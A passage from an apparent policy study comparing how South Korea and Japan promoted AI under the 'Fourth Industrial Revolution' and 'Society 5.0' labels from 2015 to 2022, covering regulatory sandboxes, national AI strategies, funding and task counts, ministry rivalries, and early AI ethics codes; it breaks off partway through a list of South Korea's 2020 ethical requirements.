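The committee chose three industries to promote: data, networks and AI, or "DNA". They depend on each other because sensors and public records supply data, fast mobile networks carry it, and AI systems learn from it. The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) puts the DNA budget at 1.16 trillion won for 2019 and 1.71 trillion won in the draft for 2020, an increase of almost half.

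Privacy law was an obstacle to the first of the three. Companies wanted to analyse personal records without asking each person again, and the government proposed amending three data laws to allow more of this with safeguards. ITU's *The Republic of Korea's ICT Journey*, a timeline from the UN telecommunications agency, describes the aim as anonymising personal information so that companies could use it safely. The committee took the same approach in a four-point plan for information security. Block Media reported that the plan would protect people's privacy, support sustainable growth and strengthen the companies that sell security products. This is a pure case of absorption, because privacy research received money on the expectation that it would bring growth and a new industry.

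### Permit first, regulate later

Many Korean regulations were positive lists, which allow only what they expressly name. This excludes new products that nobody had thought of when the list was written. The government wanted to switch to negative lists, which allow anything they don't forbid.

In 2018 South Korea made "permit first, regulate later" a legal principle for new technology. The first regulatory sandboxes, which give companies time-limited exemptions from existing rules, opened on 17 January 2019. A company can apply for three kinds of help:

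- a prompt check, to find out whether any existing rule applies to its product;
- a special case, to test a product that a rule would otherwise block;
- a temporary permission, to put a product on the market before the permanent rules are ready.

The start-up Huinno obtained a special case for monitoring patients' hearts with a wearable device. The telecoms company KT and the payment firm Kakao Pay received temporary permission to send official notices to people's phones. If officials agree that a law needs changing but want more evidence of safety, the company can ask for the revision and extend its trial, according to *Hot Clips*, a bulletin of the Korea Communications Agency.

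The case for the sandboxes is that officials learn more about a new product's risks from a supervised trial than from guessing. A ban on wearable heart monitors also harms patients whose irregular heartbeats then go unnoticed. The objection is that the public bears the risk during a trial, often without knowing that the trial is happening.

The South Korean government describes the sandbox as open to products that "do not harm the lives and safety of the people". This wording protects product safety much better than ethics. It gives grounds to refuse a dangerous machine, but it doesn't obviously rule out a hiring program that rejects women or a camera system that tracks shoppers, since neither injures anyone physically.

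The government also approved cases faster than it changed the rules. By November 2019 it had approved 156 cases, including 60 in finance and 40 in information technology. Thirty of the information technology cases needed changes to laws or technical standards, and the government could name two where that work had begun. Ten months is a short time to change a law, so this may only have been a slow start.

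Later results are hard to interpret. KCA credits the information technology sandbox with 114.6 billion won in sales and 4,097 new jobs by the end of 2022, but ITU gives sales of 158.9 billion won for 2020 alone, so the two must be counting different things. Both measure success by sales, investment and jobs, which don't show whether anyone was harmed.

### Jongheon Kim's charge

The most direct academic criticism of these policies is Jongheon Kim's *Promoting the ICT Industry for the future with fears from the past* (2021). Kim analysed policy documents and media coverage to explain why talk of the Fourth Industrial Revolution became central to technology policy in South Korea but not in other developed countries.

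Kim concludes that political and economic elites deliberately brought in the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution. It gave them new momentum for promoting information technology and a justification for deregulation, and it revived the older vision of the developmental state. They combined the hope that South Korea would finally become a fully developed country with the fear of "being colonized again". Japan, which had industrialised first, ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, so falling behind in an industrial revolution can sound like a threat to national independence. People who accept that comparison will also accept measures that favour industry, because the alternative seems much worse.

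Official texts contain milder versions of this fear. I-KOREA 4.0 says that Korea came late to the second industrial revolution and succeeded in the third. The 2019 strategy lists Japan's export controls on South Korea among the threats to the economy. Neither passage mentions colonial rule, but Korean readers would think of it anyway.

Kim's claim about deregulation is well supported, since the government used the Fourth Industrial Revolution to justify both the reform programme of February 2017 and the sandboxes. It is less clear how much difference the slogan made. If elites already wanted fewer rules and used the phrase as a pretext, they might have found another, and AlphaGo alone would have been a good one. South Korea had promoted intelligent robots since 2003, long before the slogan arrived from Davos, and Moon's liberal government kept the direction of the 2016 plan it inherited from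 Park's conservative one. A deregulatory bill that failed before 2016 and passed afterwards with the slogan attached would be better evidence that the slogan mattered.

Moon's defenders can point out that his government called its programme "people-centered" and inherited a plan in which ethics was already a task. His government also spent money on people whom automation might hurt. It raised unemployment benefit from 50% to 60% of a worker's average salary and extended the maximum period from eight months to nine. It also planned a new allowance of 500,000 won a month for six months for jobseekers from poor families. These measures directly address the public's main fear, so the "people-centered" label had substance.

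But they don't address Kim's objection. A government can insure workers against losing their jobs to AI and still remove rules that would protect them from AI as patients, borrowers or passengers. Generous insurance may even make deregulation easier to accept.

### Counting the hundred tasks

On 28 October 2019 Moon told a conference of software developers that he wanted South Korea to "approve first, regulate later". He opened with the story of an elderly man who had collapsed at home and called for help to an AI speaker, which alerted the rescue services. "The more people use AI without fear, the more our industry can grow," he said. In the last sentence of his programme, he promised to pay special attention to ethics and to changes in the job market.

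The cabinet approved the national AI strategy on 17 December. Officials forecast an economic effect of up to 455 trillion won by 2030. They divided the work into three areas, nine strategies and 100 tasks, and an annex lists every task with the ministry in charge of it.

| Area | Strategies and number of tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI ecosystem | Infrastructure 13, technology 7, regulation and law 2, start-ups 5 | 27 |
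| Use of AI | Talent and education 21, industry 23, digital government 16 | 60 |
| People-centred AI | Jobs 9, preventing "dysfunction" and establishing ethics 4 | 13 |

The ninth and last strategy, on "dysfunction" and ethics, therefore has 4% of the tasks. One of its four tasks is to use AI against cyberattacks, which concerns general security more than the safety of AI. Another is to develop technology against deepfakes and similar misuse. The other two are a code of ethics with teaching materials and a system to support policy on protecting users, so on a strict count 2% of the tasks concern ethics.

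A fairer count includes three tasks from other parts of the list, two on testing and reviewing AI medical devices and one on a framework law for the AI era. These bring the total to 7%. Adding the nine tasks on jobs would raise it to 16%, but that would mean counting unemployment insurance as AI safety.

Counting tasks gives each one equal weight, but a good law can matter more than fifty subsidies. The framework law is the best example, because its draft contents included privacy, ethical standards and "kill switches", meaning emergency stops for AI systems. Officials also asked whether kill switches would need to be backed by criminal penalties. This was the strongest safety idea in the strategy, and it appeared in the chapter on "drastic regulatory innovation", a few pages after the promise to approve first and regulate later.

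Some of it became law. The later framework act on intelligent informatization has articles on social impact assessments, safety protection measures, privacy by design and ethics, according to the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI). It is unclear from the titles whether any authority can punish a company that ignores these articles.

The South Korean government planned to spend 1.01 trillion won on AI chips over ten years and 394 billion won on an AI cluster in the city of Gwangju, but it gave no figure for the code of ethics or the protection of users. It also had no way to measure progress on ethics. The only numerical target in its strategy on dysfunction and ethics was a higher rank in an international cybersecurity index, which could improve without AI systems becoming fairer.

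The tasks also include some of the practices that a code of ethics ought to govern. One would let developers use a secure space to train an airport identification system on 90 million facial records held by the Ministry of Justice. Three others would use AI to predict crime, run cameras in prisons and control inmates' accommodation with smart bands. All four involve watching people, and the entire strategy on dysfunction and ethics has the same number of tasks. Officials filed the facial records task under AI infrastructure and the other three under digital government.

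The consultation may explain part of this, since people who build and sell AI will naturally ask for data, chips and engineers. The science ministry heard from about 150 private-sector experts at 13 meetings. Its account names Samsung, LG, Hyundai, Naver, Kakao and other companies, along with academics and public agencies, but no trade union, consumer group or human rights organisation.

The priority and funding that the strategy gives ethics fit the marginalisation hypothesis fairly well. Moon's remark about fear fits absorption. However, the industrial-revolution slogan can't be the whole explanation, because Japan had adopted the same Davos vocabulary and still published its AI principles earlier than South Korea. The strategy lists Japanese principles from March 2019 and Chinese ones from June 2019, while South Korea scheduled its own AI code for 2020.

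### What the committee thought of itself

The strategy gave the committee a second role as the national AI committee. In April 2020, at the start of its third term, the committee reviewed its record, which the reporter Buaeri quotes in *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function, Reflecting on "Tada Issue" Response*. The committee claimed credit for building the social consensus behind the amended data laws. But it admitted "failing to lead discussions on sensitive issues such as Tada", an app for hailing a van with a driver, which taxi drivers had fought bitterly. It also said that it had not driven much real change in government policy.

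Both admissions matter for judging the slogan. The data laws mainly helped companies that wanted more data, so the committee succeeded where its work suited industry. In the harder case of Tada, a new service threatened the income of an organised group of workers, and the committee had little to offer, although it was created to prepare the country for disruption. If the committee hardly changed what ministries did, then the ministries, not the committee, made AI policy, as the weak-effect hypothesis would predict. The committee had a reason to say it had little influence, because it was asking for a stronger role, but few public bodies invent failures to support such a request.

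For its third term, the committee planned to meet every quarter and make recommendations two or three times a year. It wanted a special committee on digital healthcare to promote the use of medical data under patients' control, and an ombudsman to help carry out the data laws. It also added misinformation and privacy violations to the subjects it would advise on. The pandemic had moved schools and clinics online, which the committee treated as both an opportunity for the industry and a source of new harms.

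By 2021 Koreans were hearing the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" less often, according to a commentator in Asia Economy, who added that its effect on the country had been too large to dismiss it as a mere slogan. The OECD lists I-KOREA 4.0 as complete, with 2022 as its final year. The committee also ended that year, when Yoon Suk Yeol succeeded Moon as president. The preference for promoting technology first and regulating it later continued after both had ended, and members of the National Assembly wrote it into their bills for a general AI law.

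## Japan, 2015 to 2022: from the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Society 5.0

The Japanese government planned for a Fourth Industrial Revolution as eagerly as South Korea's, but it soon made the revolution part of a larger goal. On 22 January 2016, a week after Schwab's book came out, the cabinet adopted a five-year science plan built around "Society 5.0", a society in which connected machines would help meet people's everyday needs. Officials used both labels for the next two years, and by 2019 Society 5.0 was the main one. If the industrial framing held ethics back in South Korea, the switch to a social goal should have helped ethics in Japan.

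### Two labels and one target

Japan's government used the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in its growth policy. The Government of Japan's *Japan Revitalization Strategy 2016* (2016) called the revolution "the most important key" to higher productivity. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government wanted to raise GDP to 600 trillion yen while the population shrank, so each worker would have to produce more. In its *Growth Strategy Update* (2016), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs expected the revolution to create 30 trillion yen of added value by 2020.

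The tone was as urgent as in Seoul. Officials wrote that Japan had a chance to win but that it was "now or never", and that waiting could be "a fatal mistake". They feared that Japanese companies would end up serving foreign platforms. They thought Japan had started late in the contest for internet data but could win the next one, for "real data" from hospitals, cars and factories. They also warned that middle incomes would collapse unless training and working practices changed. Their remedies included compulsory programming lessons, fast residence permits for skilled foreigners and lower regulatory costs for business.

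The accompanying list of measures (Government of Japan, 2016) covered product safety in much more detail than ethics. Officials wanted drones to deliver packages within about three years, and they promised performance standards, help with collision avoidance and a decision by that summer on how to ensure safety. They promised only "continual discussion" of international principles for AI and of its social and ethical issues, with no deadline. South Korea's I-KOREA 4.0 had the same imbalance a year later. But the Japanese officials did name controllability as a subject for the principles, so industrial planners were aware of the problem of control by June 2016.

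The two labels were always closely linked. The growth strategy explained Society 5.0 in a footnote, and the government promised to coordinate the two efforts. *600 Trillion Yen GDP Target STI Policies for Moving Toward Society 5.0!* (Harayama, 2016) put both labels on one slide with the GDP target. Yuko Harayama was an executive member of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the Cabinet Office body that drew up the science plan. *Japan’s Economic Growth Strategy through realizing Industrial Revolution 4.0 (Society 5.0)* (Matsunaga, 2017) treated the two labels as synonyms.

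In 2017 the government made Society 5.0 the goal and the technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, such as AI and robots, the means of reaching it. The Government of Japan (2017) named Society 5.0 as the key to ending "secular stagnation", meaning long-lasting weak growth. Mayumi Fukuyama, a manager at Hitachi, explained in an article for the Japan Economic Foundation that Japan would reach Society 5.0 by bringing these technologies into every industry and into daily life. In March 2017 the economy ministry, METI, likewise presented its "Connected Industries" programme as industry's contribution to a human-centred Society 5.0. Growth remained a central purpose under both labels. A year later the Government of Japan's *Future Investment Strategy 2018* (2018) still described its measures as ways to raise productivity.

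### Five societies

In an interview for Hitachi's *Japan's Science and Technology Policies for Addressing Global Social Challenges*, Harayama explained the "5.0" in Society 5.0. Society 1.0 was based on hunting and gathering, Society 2.0 on farming, and Society 3.0 on industry and mass production. Society 4.0 is the information society, which creates value by connecting information in networks, and Society 5.0 builds on it. This scheme treats industry as one stage in a longer history, whereas Schwab counts revolutions within industry.

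Society 5.0 owes little to Davos. A Cabinet Office translation of the council's report from December 2015, before Schwab's book was published, already includes the concept and its place in the sequence. It also uses the phrase "so-called fourth industrial revolution", for which officials cited manufacturing programmes in Germany, the United States and China.

Sensors would collect data from roads, homes and factories, AI would analyse it, and the results would guide machines and services. Many such systems already existed separately, so the new step was to link them. The Government of Japan's *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016) lists eleven systems to develop and then connect. Officials chose transport, energy and manufacturing as the core systems, partly because these could improve industrial competitiveness. Community care for older people was among the systems to be linked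 later, even though the plan focused on people and Japan's population was ageing.

The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* page calls the vision "human-centered" because it combines economic development with solutions to social problems. In the plan, this mostly meant that everyone would receive the goods and services they needed, in the right amount, whatever their age, gender, region or language. An 85-year-old in a mountain village without a bus might get a driverless taxi to the hospital, which would improve her life. But if the hospital's software put her near the bottom of a waiting list, the definition would give her no right to learn why. South Korea's "human-centred" plan had a similar gap.

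The plan did cover some harms. It predicted that cyberattacks would do more physical damage as more machines went online, and it described better security as a source of "industrial value and international competitiveness", which is a clear example of absorption. It also called for research on personal data and the responsibility of manufacturers, and promised deregulation in the next sentence.

Ethics had its own passage on page 62, in the sixth of seven chapters, under the heading of ethical, legal and social initiatives. Researchers call the study of a technology's ethical, legal and social implications ELSI. The government would bring together the people concerned, commission research, estimate benefits, costs and unintended uses, and design a framework that balanced them. It would write ethical guidelines "as and when necessary".

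The reasons for this passage predate both slogans. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023) traces the first mention of ELSI in a Japanese policy document to 2004 and notes that the two previous science plans also had sections on it. According to the 2016 plan, the 2011 nuclear accident and recent research misconduct had also led people to question the relationship between science and society. These events and the precedent set by earlier plans explain the ethics passage better than any theory of industrial revolutions.

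### Why officials chose a social goal

Carraz and Harayama give an insider's account of the choice in *Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads*. They begin with Japan's record of industrial planning, which officials did well only while they knew what they were copying. From 1975 to 1985 the government and the big electronics companies ran a 130-billion-yen programme to catch up in computer chips, with the state paying 22%, and the companies became world leaders. In the 1980s the government tried to overtake IBM with an entirely new kind of computer, the Fifth Generation, but advances in ordinary microprocessors made the project's goals obsolete before it ended.

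Harayama's council therefore decided to prepare for technologies it couldn't foresee, and to give researchers and companies a direction for society instead of a list of machines to build. Harayama told Hitachi that the council wanted to "reverse our way of thinking" and start with the kind of society that makes people happy. This was partly a continuation of the previous science plan, for 2011 to 2015, which had already moved towards social problems after the earthquake and tsunami of 2011.

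Japan's demographics were another reason to look beyond manufacturing. Fukuyama cites a forecast that the labour force would shrink from 77 million to 53 million by 2050, while annual social security costs would rise from 120 trillion yen in 2015 to 150 trillion in 2025. A programme for smarter factories on the German model would have done little for hospitals, buses or nursing homes.

The social goal also had a commercial purpose. Other countries will age too, and the science plan aimed to export the systems that Japan developed for its own problems. Business leaders saw the benefit to industry at once. Keidanren, the main business federation, endorsed Society 5.0 in April 2016, and Hitachi, NEC, Fujitsu, Toyota and Panasonic built it into their strategies. Their quick support suggests that they did not expect the policy to restrain them.

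Keidanren also listed five "walls" that stood in the way: divisions between ministries, the legal system, technology, human resources and social acceptance. By including social acceptance, Keidanren treated public doubt as an obstacle to get past, much as Schwab had.

### Three ministries and one technology

The wall between ministries was real. Wright interviewed three experts who had helped write Japan's AI principles, and one of them described a "political struggle between three ministries" over who should own AI. Each ministry had a stake in a different description:

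- METI would lead if AI was an industry.
- The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which regulates telecoms, would lead if AI was a network.
- The Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology would lead if AI was a technology, because it funds research.

According to this expert, the contest is why MIC spoke of an "AI network society" when "AI" would have been enough. In October 2016 the ministry convened a Conference toward AI Network Society, which produced two of Japan's early sets of AI guidelines. Another of Wright's interviewees thought the phrase expressed a Japanese way of seeing people and machines as interdependent, without the sharp Western division between subject and object. The bureaucratic explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for why MIC in particular chose the word "network", though it rests on one person's recollection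 in 2021.

Competition between ministries also gave each one a reason to publish guidelines, because, as Wright suggests, presenting principles abroad was a way to claim jurisdiction at home. This may help explain why Japan had AI principles before South Korea, although both governments had adopted the same slogan. It also meant that several bodies were supposed to be in charge. The 2016 growth strategy alone created a Public-Private Council for the Fourth Industrial Revolution as a "command center" and gave a new AI technology council "control tower functions". In 2018 the Cabinet Office, which ranks above the ministries, took over the work on AI ethics with its own council.

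This is good evidence for the weak-effect hypothesis. MIC would have wanted a role in AI policy whatever the slogan, and its wish to show leadership seems to have contributed more to AI ethics than the word "society" did.

### AI Strategy 2019

The government had already issued an Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy in March 2017. That was a roadmap for bringing AI into industry, and according to Asia Times it concentrated on productivity, health and care, and mobility. A broader strategy followed in 2019, six months before South Korea's. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), dated 11 June, had the subtitle "AI for Everyone: People, Industries, Regions and Governments". Its diagnosis was bleak. Competition between the United States and China had "left Japan in a position of having fallen behind", and the government set four objectives in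 response:

- to train and attract people for the AI era;
- to lead the world in applying AI to real-world industry;
- to build technology for a sustainable and diverse society, with particular attention to women, older people and foreigners;
- to lead international networks for AI research, education and infrastructure.

The diverse society comes closest to the promise of Society 5.0, but it is more about including people as workers and users than about protecting them from systems that treat them unfairly.

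Training had the most specific targets. Slides for a committee on AI, Council of Europe's *Japanʼs AI Strategy and Society Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2020), give the numbers that Japan wanted to reach by 2025:

| Level of AI and data skills | Group | People a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic literacy | All high-school graduates | 1,000,000 |
| Basic literacy | All university and college graduates | 500,000 |
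| Able to apply AI in their own field | Half of university and college graduates | 250,000 |
| Expert | Researchers and engineers | 2,000 |

These figures are ambitious because they would mean teaching AI to a whole generation, not just future engineers. The training could also help ethics indirectly, since people who understand the basics are better able to question a bad system.

The same slides present ethics as a separate focus area, alongside research and education, and industry and society. This gives ethics more prominence than it had in South Korea's strategy, where it came last. The slides give no number for ethics. The content of this focus area was the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a Cabinet Office council had published in March 2019.

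The strategy also committed the government to the "immediate removal of institutional and policy obstacles" and companies to complying with the Social Principles. These commitments were unequal, because anyone could check whether a ministry had repealed a rule, but nobody had the power to punish a company that ignored the principles. According to Wright, Yuichiro Anzai, who chaired the strategy's advisory council, later described ELSI as a key initiative for achieving the four objectives. By 2019, ethics had a respected place in Japanese AI policy because officials thought it would help AI succeed.

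### Goals in place of rules

Officials at METI had worried about outdated laws for years before the Forum's agile governance programme began in 2018. The ministry's 2019 report *Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0*, which Wright summarises, argued that lawmakers should stop fixing detailed rules in advance. Instead, they should set goals and use incentives and stronger accountability to make sure that companies respect human rights, fairness and safety.

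A conventional rule for a chemical tank might require the owner to shut the plant once a year so that an inspector can look inside the tank. A goal-based rule would require that the tank not leak and leave the owner to prove it, perhaps with sensors that check the metal every minute. The 2016 growth strategy had already promised more flexible regulation for plants that monitored themselves continuously. METI now wanted to extend this approach to software and to the connected systems of Society 5.0.

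A second report, subtitled *A Guide to Designing and Implementing Agile Governance*, followed in 2021. It listed privacy, freedom of movement and fair competition among the goals, and recommended that governance change as technology and society did. METI also issued an interim report on AI governance in Japan that year. METI's plan was more radical than South Korea's sandboxes because it would have replaced the detailed rules for everyone.

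The argument for setting goals rather than detailed rules is strong where technology changes quickly. A detailed rule written for facial recognition in 2019 would not have helped regulate the chatbots of 2023, but a duty not to discriminate would have covered both. Goals can also be stricter than procedures, since a company that hurts someone cannot excuse itself by showing that it followed every step.

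Fairness is much harder to measure than a leak. Suppose a bank's software rejects more loan applications from women than from men. The bank may call the system fair because it treats applicants with equal incomes the same, while a rejected applicant may reply that women earn less for the same work. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness the law requires. A regulator then needs enough staff to check the bank's evidence and the power to penalize the bank if that evidence is poor.

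Japanese officials' choice of soft law for AI was separate from their preference for setting goals, though the two are easy to confuse because officials favoured both. Goals can be binding, as when governments fine companies that exceed limits on factory emissions. Officials kept to soft law for years, and the AI Promotion Act of 2025 contained no penalties.

### The 2022 update

In April 2022 the government published the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022). In a shorter overview with the same title, the Cabinet Office counted 154 of the 171 measures due by March 2021, or 90%, as on schedule. The government also reported that universities and colleges had 78 certified courses in data science and AI, 116 organisations had joined a national research network, and farmers in 148 districts had tried smart agriculture.

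The Cabinet Office admitted that the measures' effects on skills, competitiveness, diversity and research had not yet fully appeared. The 90% figure mostly shows that ministries did what they had planned on schedule, which doesn't mean the measures achieved much.

The main addition was a fifth objective, to protect lives and property in pandemics and large disasters. Officials had first introduced it in 2021, and they numbered it zero, which put it at the top of the list. The Cabinet Office had in mind COVID-19, a great earthquake under Tokyo or along the Nankai Trough off the Pacific coast, and an eruption of Mount Fuji. It wanted "digital twins", computer models that mirror real places, to support rescue and rebuilding. The objective concerned using AI to protect people rather than protecting them from AI.

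Officials addressed dangers from AI itself under the heading of "responsible AI". They wanted AI infrastructure to be fair, transparent and able to withstand cyberattacks. They also wanted systems that could explain their decisions, which they expected to give Japan "competitive advantages" in quality, security and safety. They listed ethics among the conditions for "social acceptance". The overview reports a view that AI is hard to introduce in Japan because people expect "excessively high quality" from it, and proposes more transparent systems and work on ELSI in response.

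A person who demands high quality from a medical AI system may be right to do so. Absorption works well if the system improves until she trusts it, because she and the manufacturer both gain. It works badly if better communication lowers her standards while the system stays the same. To its credit, the Cabinet Office asked for better technology as well as persuasion, but it gave no way to distinguish these two outcomes.

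Officials knew of stricter options. The overview notes the European Union's April 2021 proposal for binding AI rules, with fines of up to 30 million euros. Japan's strategy continued to rely on companies to comply with the Social Principles.

### People first, or a society ready for AI

The journalist Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, offers the most favourable reading of Society 5.0. He sees the Japanese vision as starting from society and treating AI as a service within a larger system, like the thermostat in a heated room, while Western debates are about whether AI will become conscious or escape control. In the Japanese vision, people choose the goals and AI may find the best way to reach them. Harayama similarly insisted that digitalisation is a means and that humans must remain the "central actors".

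The Social Principles, however, also call for an "AI-ready society", defined as "a society adapted to the use of AI". Education, social systems, industry, innovation and governance would have to change so that Japan could get the most out of the technology. Wright objects that this makes social development depend on technical development, when it should be the other way round. The criticism resembles Schiølin's charge of future essentialism, since people may discuss how society should adapt to AI but not whether it should.

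The two readings are usually compatible. For example, a bus company has to reorganise its timetable before driverless buses can help anyone, and passengers won't mind the change. The readings conflict when someone would be better off if a technology came more slowly or not at all.

Nursing care is such a case. The government's 2016 growth strategy promised robots and sensors that would relieve nurses of paperwork and heavy lifting, so that they could give patients more careful attention. In the same section, the government said it would review staffing standards for nursing care. Residents gain if a home buys a lifting robot and keeps its nurses, but they may have less human contact if the government then lets the home employ fewer. Because the labour force is shrinking, the realistic alternative might be no nurse and no robot, so lowering the standards isn't necessarily wrong. But under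 a policy that puts people first, the government ought to consult the residents.

The government's 2016 science plan promised to involve the public through round-table meetings, open discussions and research that citizens help to design. Harayama especially wanted women and young people to take part. Yet Carraz and Harayama concede that including bottom-up ideas was "a big challenge" even while the council was writing the plan. They also say that everyone involved must act responsibly if Society 5.0 is to "gain public acceptance". Krikke is right that nothing in the design requires AI to set society's aims, but in practice the people who set them were mostly officials, companies and invited experts.

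### A promise from the 1960s

Japanese officials had made similar promises about computers for half a century. Wright calls Society 5.0 a continuation, even a rebranding, of the talk about an "information society" that began at the end of the 1960s. In 1972 the Japan Computer Usage Development Institute predicted that automation would shorten working hours and bring a "blossoming of intellectual creativity", followed by a harmonious, classless society "based on new ethical standards". The historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki examined this vision in *Beyond Computopia* (1988). She expected insecure jobs, lost skills and more surveillance by companies and the state, and Wright thinks events have largely proved her right.

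This history weakens the case that the Davos slogan changed Japanese policy. The belief that new machines would improve society if it adapted to them was more than forty years old when Schwab's book appeared, and so was the habit of describing ethics as something that would arrive with the technology.

Society 5.0 only partly continued the ideas of the 1970s. The earlier forecasters wrote after years of rapid growth, while Japan drew up Society 5.0 as it faced a shrinking workforce and crumbling roads and bridges, and the plan named more specific problems for AI to solve. Some of the earlier promises were also still unfulfilled. According to the Cabinet Office, COVID-19 exposed an "unbelievable delay" in digitisation, as public bodies and companies were unsure who owned which data and still passed information on paper.

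## Ethics charters and principles, 2007 to 2020

Between 2007 and 2020, officials and researchers in South Korea and Japan wrote at least eight codes of ethics for robots or AI. No authority could punish anyone for breaking them. The oldest predates the Davos slogan "Fourth Industrial Revolution" by nine years, and the phrase appears in neither of the two national codes, Japan's of 2019 and South Korea's of 2020. But the drafters explained what they thought ethics was for and which harms worried them, so the codes are good evidence of how far industrial aims had shaped official thinking.

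### A robot charter before the slogan

The South Korean government drafted a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007. Its legal basis was Article 18 of a law to promote intelligent robots, which took effect soon afterwards. Robot ethics was a new subject abroad too. A robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, had issued a World Robot Declaration in 2004, and European researchers had published a roadmap in 2006. Korean officials hoped that a charter would give the country's robot industry an ethical foundation for growth, so ethics was already becoming part of industrial policy long before Schwab's book on the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

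The government never adopted the charter. One likely reason is that most Korean robots worked in factories, where the public rarely met them. Even in 2022, sales of industrial robots were about three times those of service robots. In 2018, when the promotion law was about to expire, some scholars tried to use public interest in the Fourth Industrial Revolution to build support for a revised charter. Their attempt didn't succeed. The law now runs until June 2028, but the charter is still a draft.

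### The maid on the cover

Japan's first AI ethics code came out of a row about sexism. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's leading association of AI researchers, held a members' competition to design its journal's cover. The editors chose a picture of a humanoid maid, a young woman holding a broom and a book. As Wright recounts in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, critics on social media attacked the picture and the shortage of women in the society. Arisa Ema, a member who studies the relationship between science and society, persuaded the society to set up an ethics committee in 2014. The committee included a consultant, a journalist and a science fiction novelist as well as AI researchers.

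The committee's 2017 guidelines covered privacy, fairness, security and accountability but omitted sexism and gender discrimination. The chair described the guidelines as "expressing what is obvious", and another member hoped they would reassure the public that researchers "are not mad scientists". The committee had no immediate plan to check papers or projects against them. The guidelines also included an article under which AI itself should follow them, so that it could become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

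The committee's rules therefore covered machines that did not yet exist but not the problem that had led to the committee's creation. The scandal explains the timing of the code better than any growth plan does, since it began two years before the Davos meeting. But it had little influence on the code's content, because the society treated it as a failure to communicate with the public.

### Guidelines for discussion abroad

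The communications ministry, MIC, published its draft AI research and development guidelines in 2017. They have nine principles:

- collaboration, meaning that systems can connect and work together;
- transparency;
- controllability;
- safety;
- security;
- privacy;
- ethics, which includes human dignity and the avoidance of unfair discrimination;
- user acceptance, which includes ease of use and a choice of services;
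- accountability.

MIC's experts wrote the guidelines for international discussion and published them in English. They insisted that it was "NOT appropriate" to treat the guidelines as a step towards regulation, and they wanted to avoid excessive burdens on developers.

One of the drafters gave Wright another reason for the soft approach. Computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars said that they must. The group could agree only on abstract wording, so "we refrained from writing principles in a manner like legal code". This recollection means that government advisers in Japan were discussing a central question of frontier safety by 2017. Doubt about whether people can control a machine is a reason to put stricter duties on its makers, so the group could as easily have decided on firmer principles.

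In 2019 MIC followed with guidelines on the use of AI, addressed to developers, service providers, users and data suppliers. They contain ten principles, each with voluntary measures to implement it. Data quality and fairness became separate principles. Controllability was no longer a separate principle, although the measures for "proper utilization" include human intervention where appropriate. The guidelines do not specifically mention human rights, unlike the 2017 guidelines, which cited international human rights law.

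### Japan's Social Principles

A council in Japan's Cabinet Office published the national code, *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, in March 2019. The code starts from three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and then sets out seven principles.

| Principle | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI must not infringe basic rights, manipulate people's decisions or make them over-dependent |
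| Education and literacy | Everyone should be able to learn the basics, including how data can be biased |
| Privacy | AI can infer a person's politics, finances and tastes from their behaviour |
| Security | AI may respond badly to rare events and deliberate attacks |
| Fair competition | No country or company should use its dominance to collect data unfairly |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | No unjustified discrimination, and suitable explanations of how AI is used |
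| Innovation | Research should cross borders, and the government should remove obstacles |

The council named more harms than the growth plans did. It warned against relying on only a few types of AI and against concentrating wealth and social influence among too few people. Neither danger would necessarily deter customers, so absorption can't fully explain the list. But the competition principle suited Japanese industry, which feared dependence on foreign platforms.

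The industrial purpose is clear elsewhere in the principles. The council presented them as necessary "in order for AI to be accepted and properly used by society". It also made deregulation part of the code of ethics by calling on the government, under the innovation principle, to reform regulation in every related field and so "reduce impeding factors". The council addressed the seven principles mainly to legislators and officials, and left developers and businesses to write their own rules in line with them.

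Eleven of the council's 25 members held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Sony's computer science laboratory. The vice-chair also led a task force on AI principles at Keidanren, the business federation. The Japan Medical Association had a seat, as did a study group on technology for older people. No trade union, consumer group or human rights organisation appears on the list. Outsiders could comment through a public consultation before the council finished, but they could not take part in the drafting.

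The council also considered a ban on the military development and use of AI. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, and such a ban would have given the code a distinctive principle. A council member told Wright that most of the others hesitated because "it's really political and it's really scary" to put that in an official document. The council dropped the ban so that other countries, particularly the United States and China, could accept the principles.

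This was probably the most specific prohibition proposed for a Japanese code, and it was dropped for diplomatic reasons, not out of concern for growth. The account comes from a single participant. The ban would have had no legal force, but it would have named a severe harm that the final principles leave out. MIC's 2017 guidelines had come closest to the subject by citing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

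### South Korea's charter and standards

South Korea's first official AI principles date from 2018, when the science ministry, the National Information Society Agency and the Information Culture Forum issued a charter and guidelines for an "intelligent information society". The four principles were publicness (AI should serve the public), accountability, controllability and transparency. The guidelines divided responsibility among developers, providers and users.

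South Korea's communications regulator published its own seven AI ethics principles in November 2019, so the country also had more than one public body writing such principles. In December 2019 the national AI strategy called for a common code, and the government presented that code on 23 December 2020 at a full meeting of the presidential committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

According to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Human-Centred AI Ethical Standards* (2020), a group of ethics specialists began work in April, compared existing codes from South Korea and abroad, and consulted experts from universities, companies and civil society for three months. The ministry released a draft to the public on 27 November, and a public hearing followed on 7 December. The ministry finished the standards less than four weeks after releasing the draft.

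There are three principles: human dignity, the public good of society, and what Asia Economy translates as the "purposiveness of technology", meaning that AI must remain a tool for human life. Ten requirements put them into practice:

- human rights;
- privacy;
- respect for diversity;
- no infringement, meaning that nobody should use AI to harm people;
- publicness;
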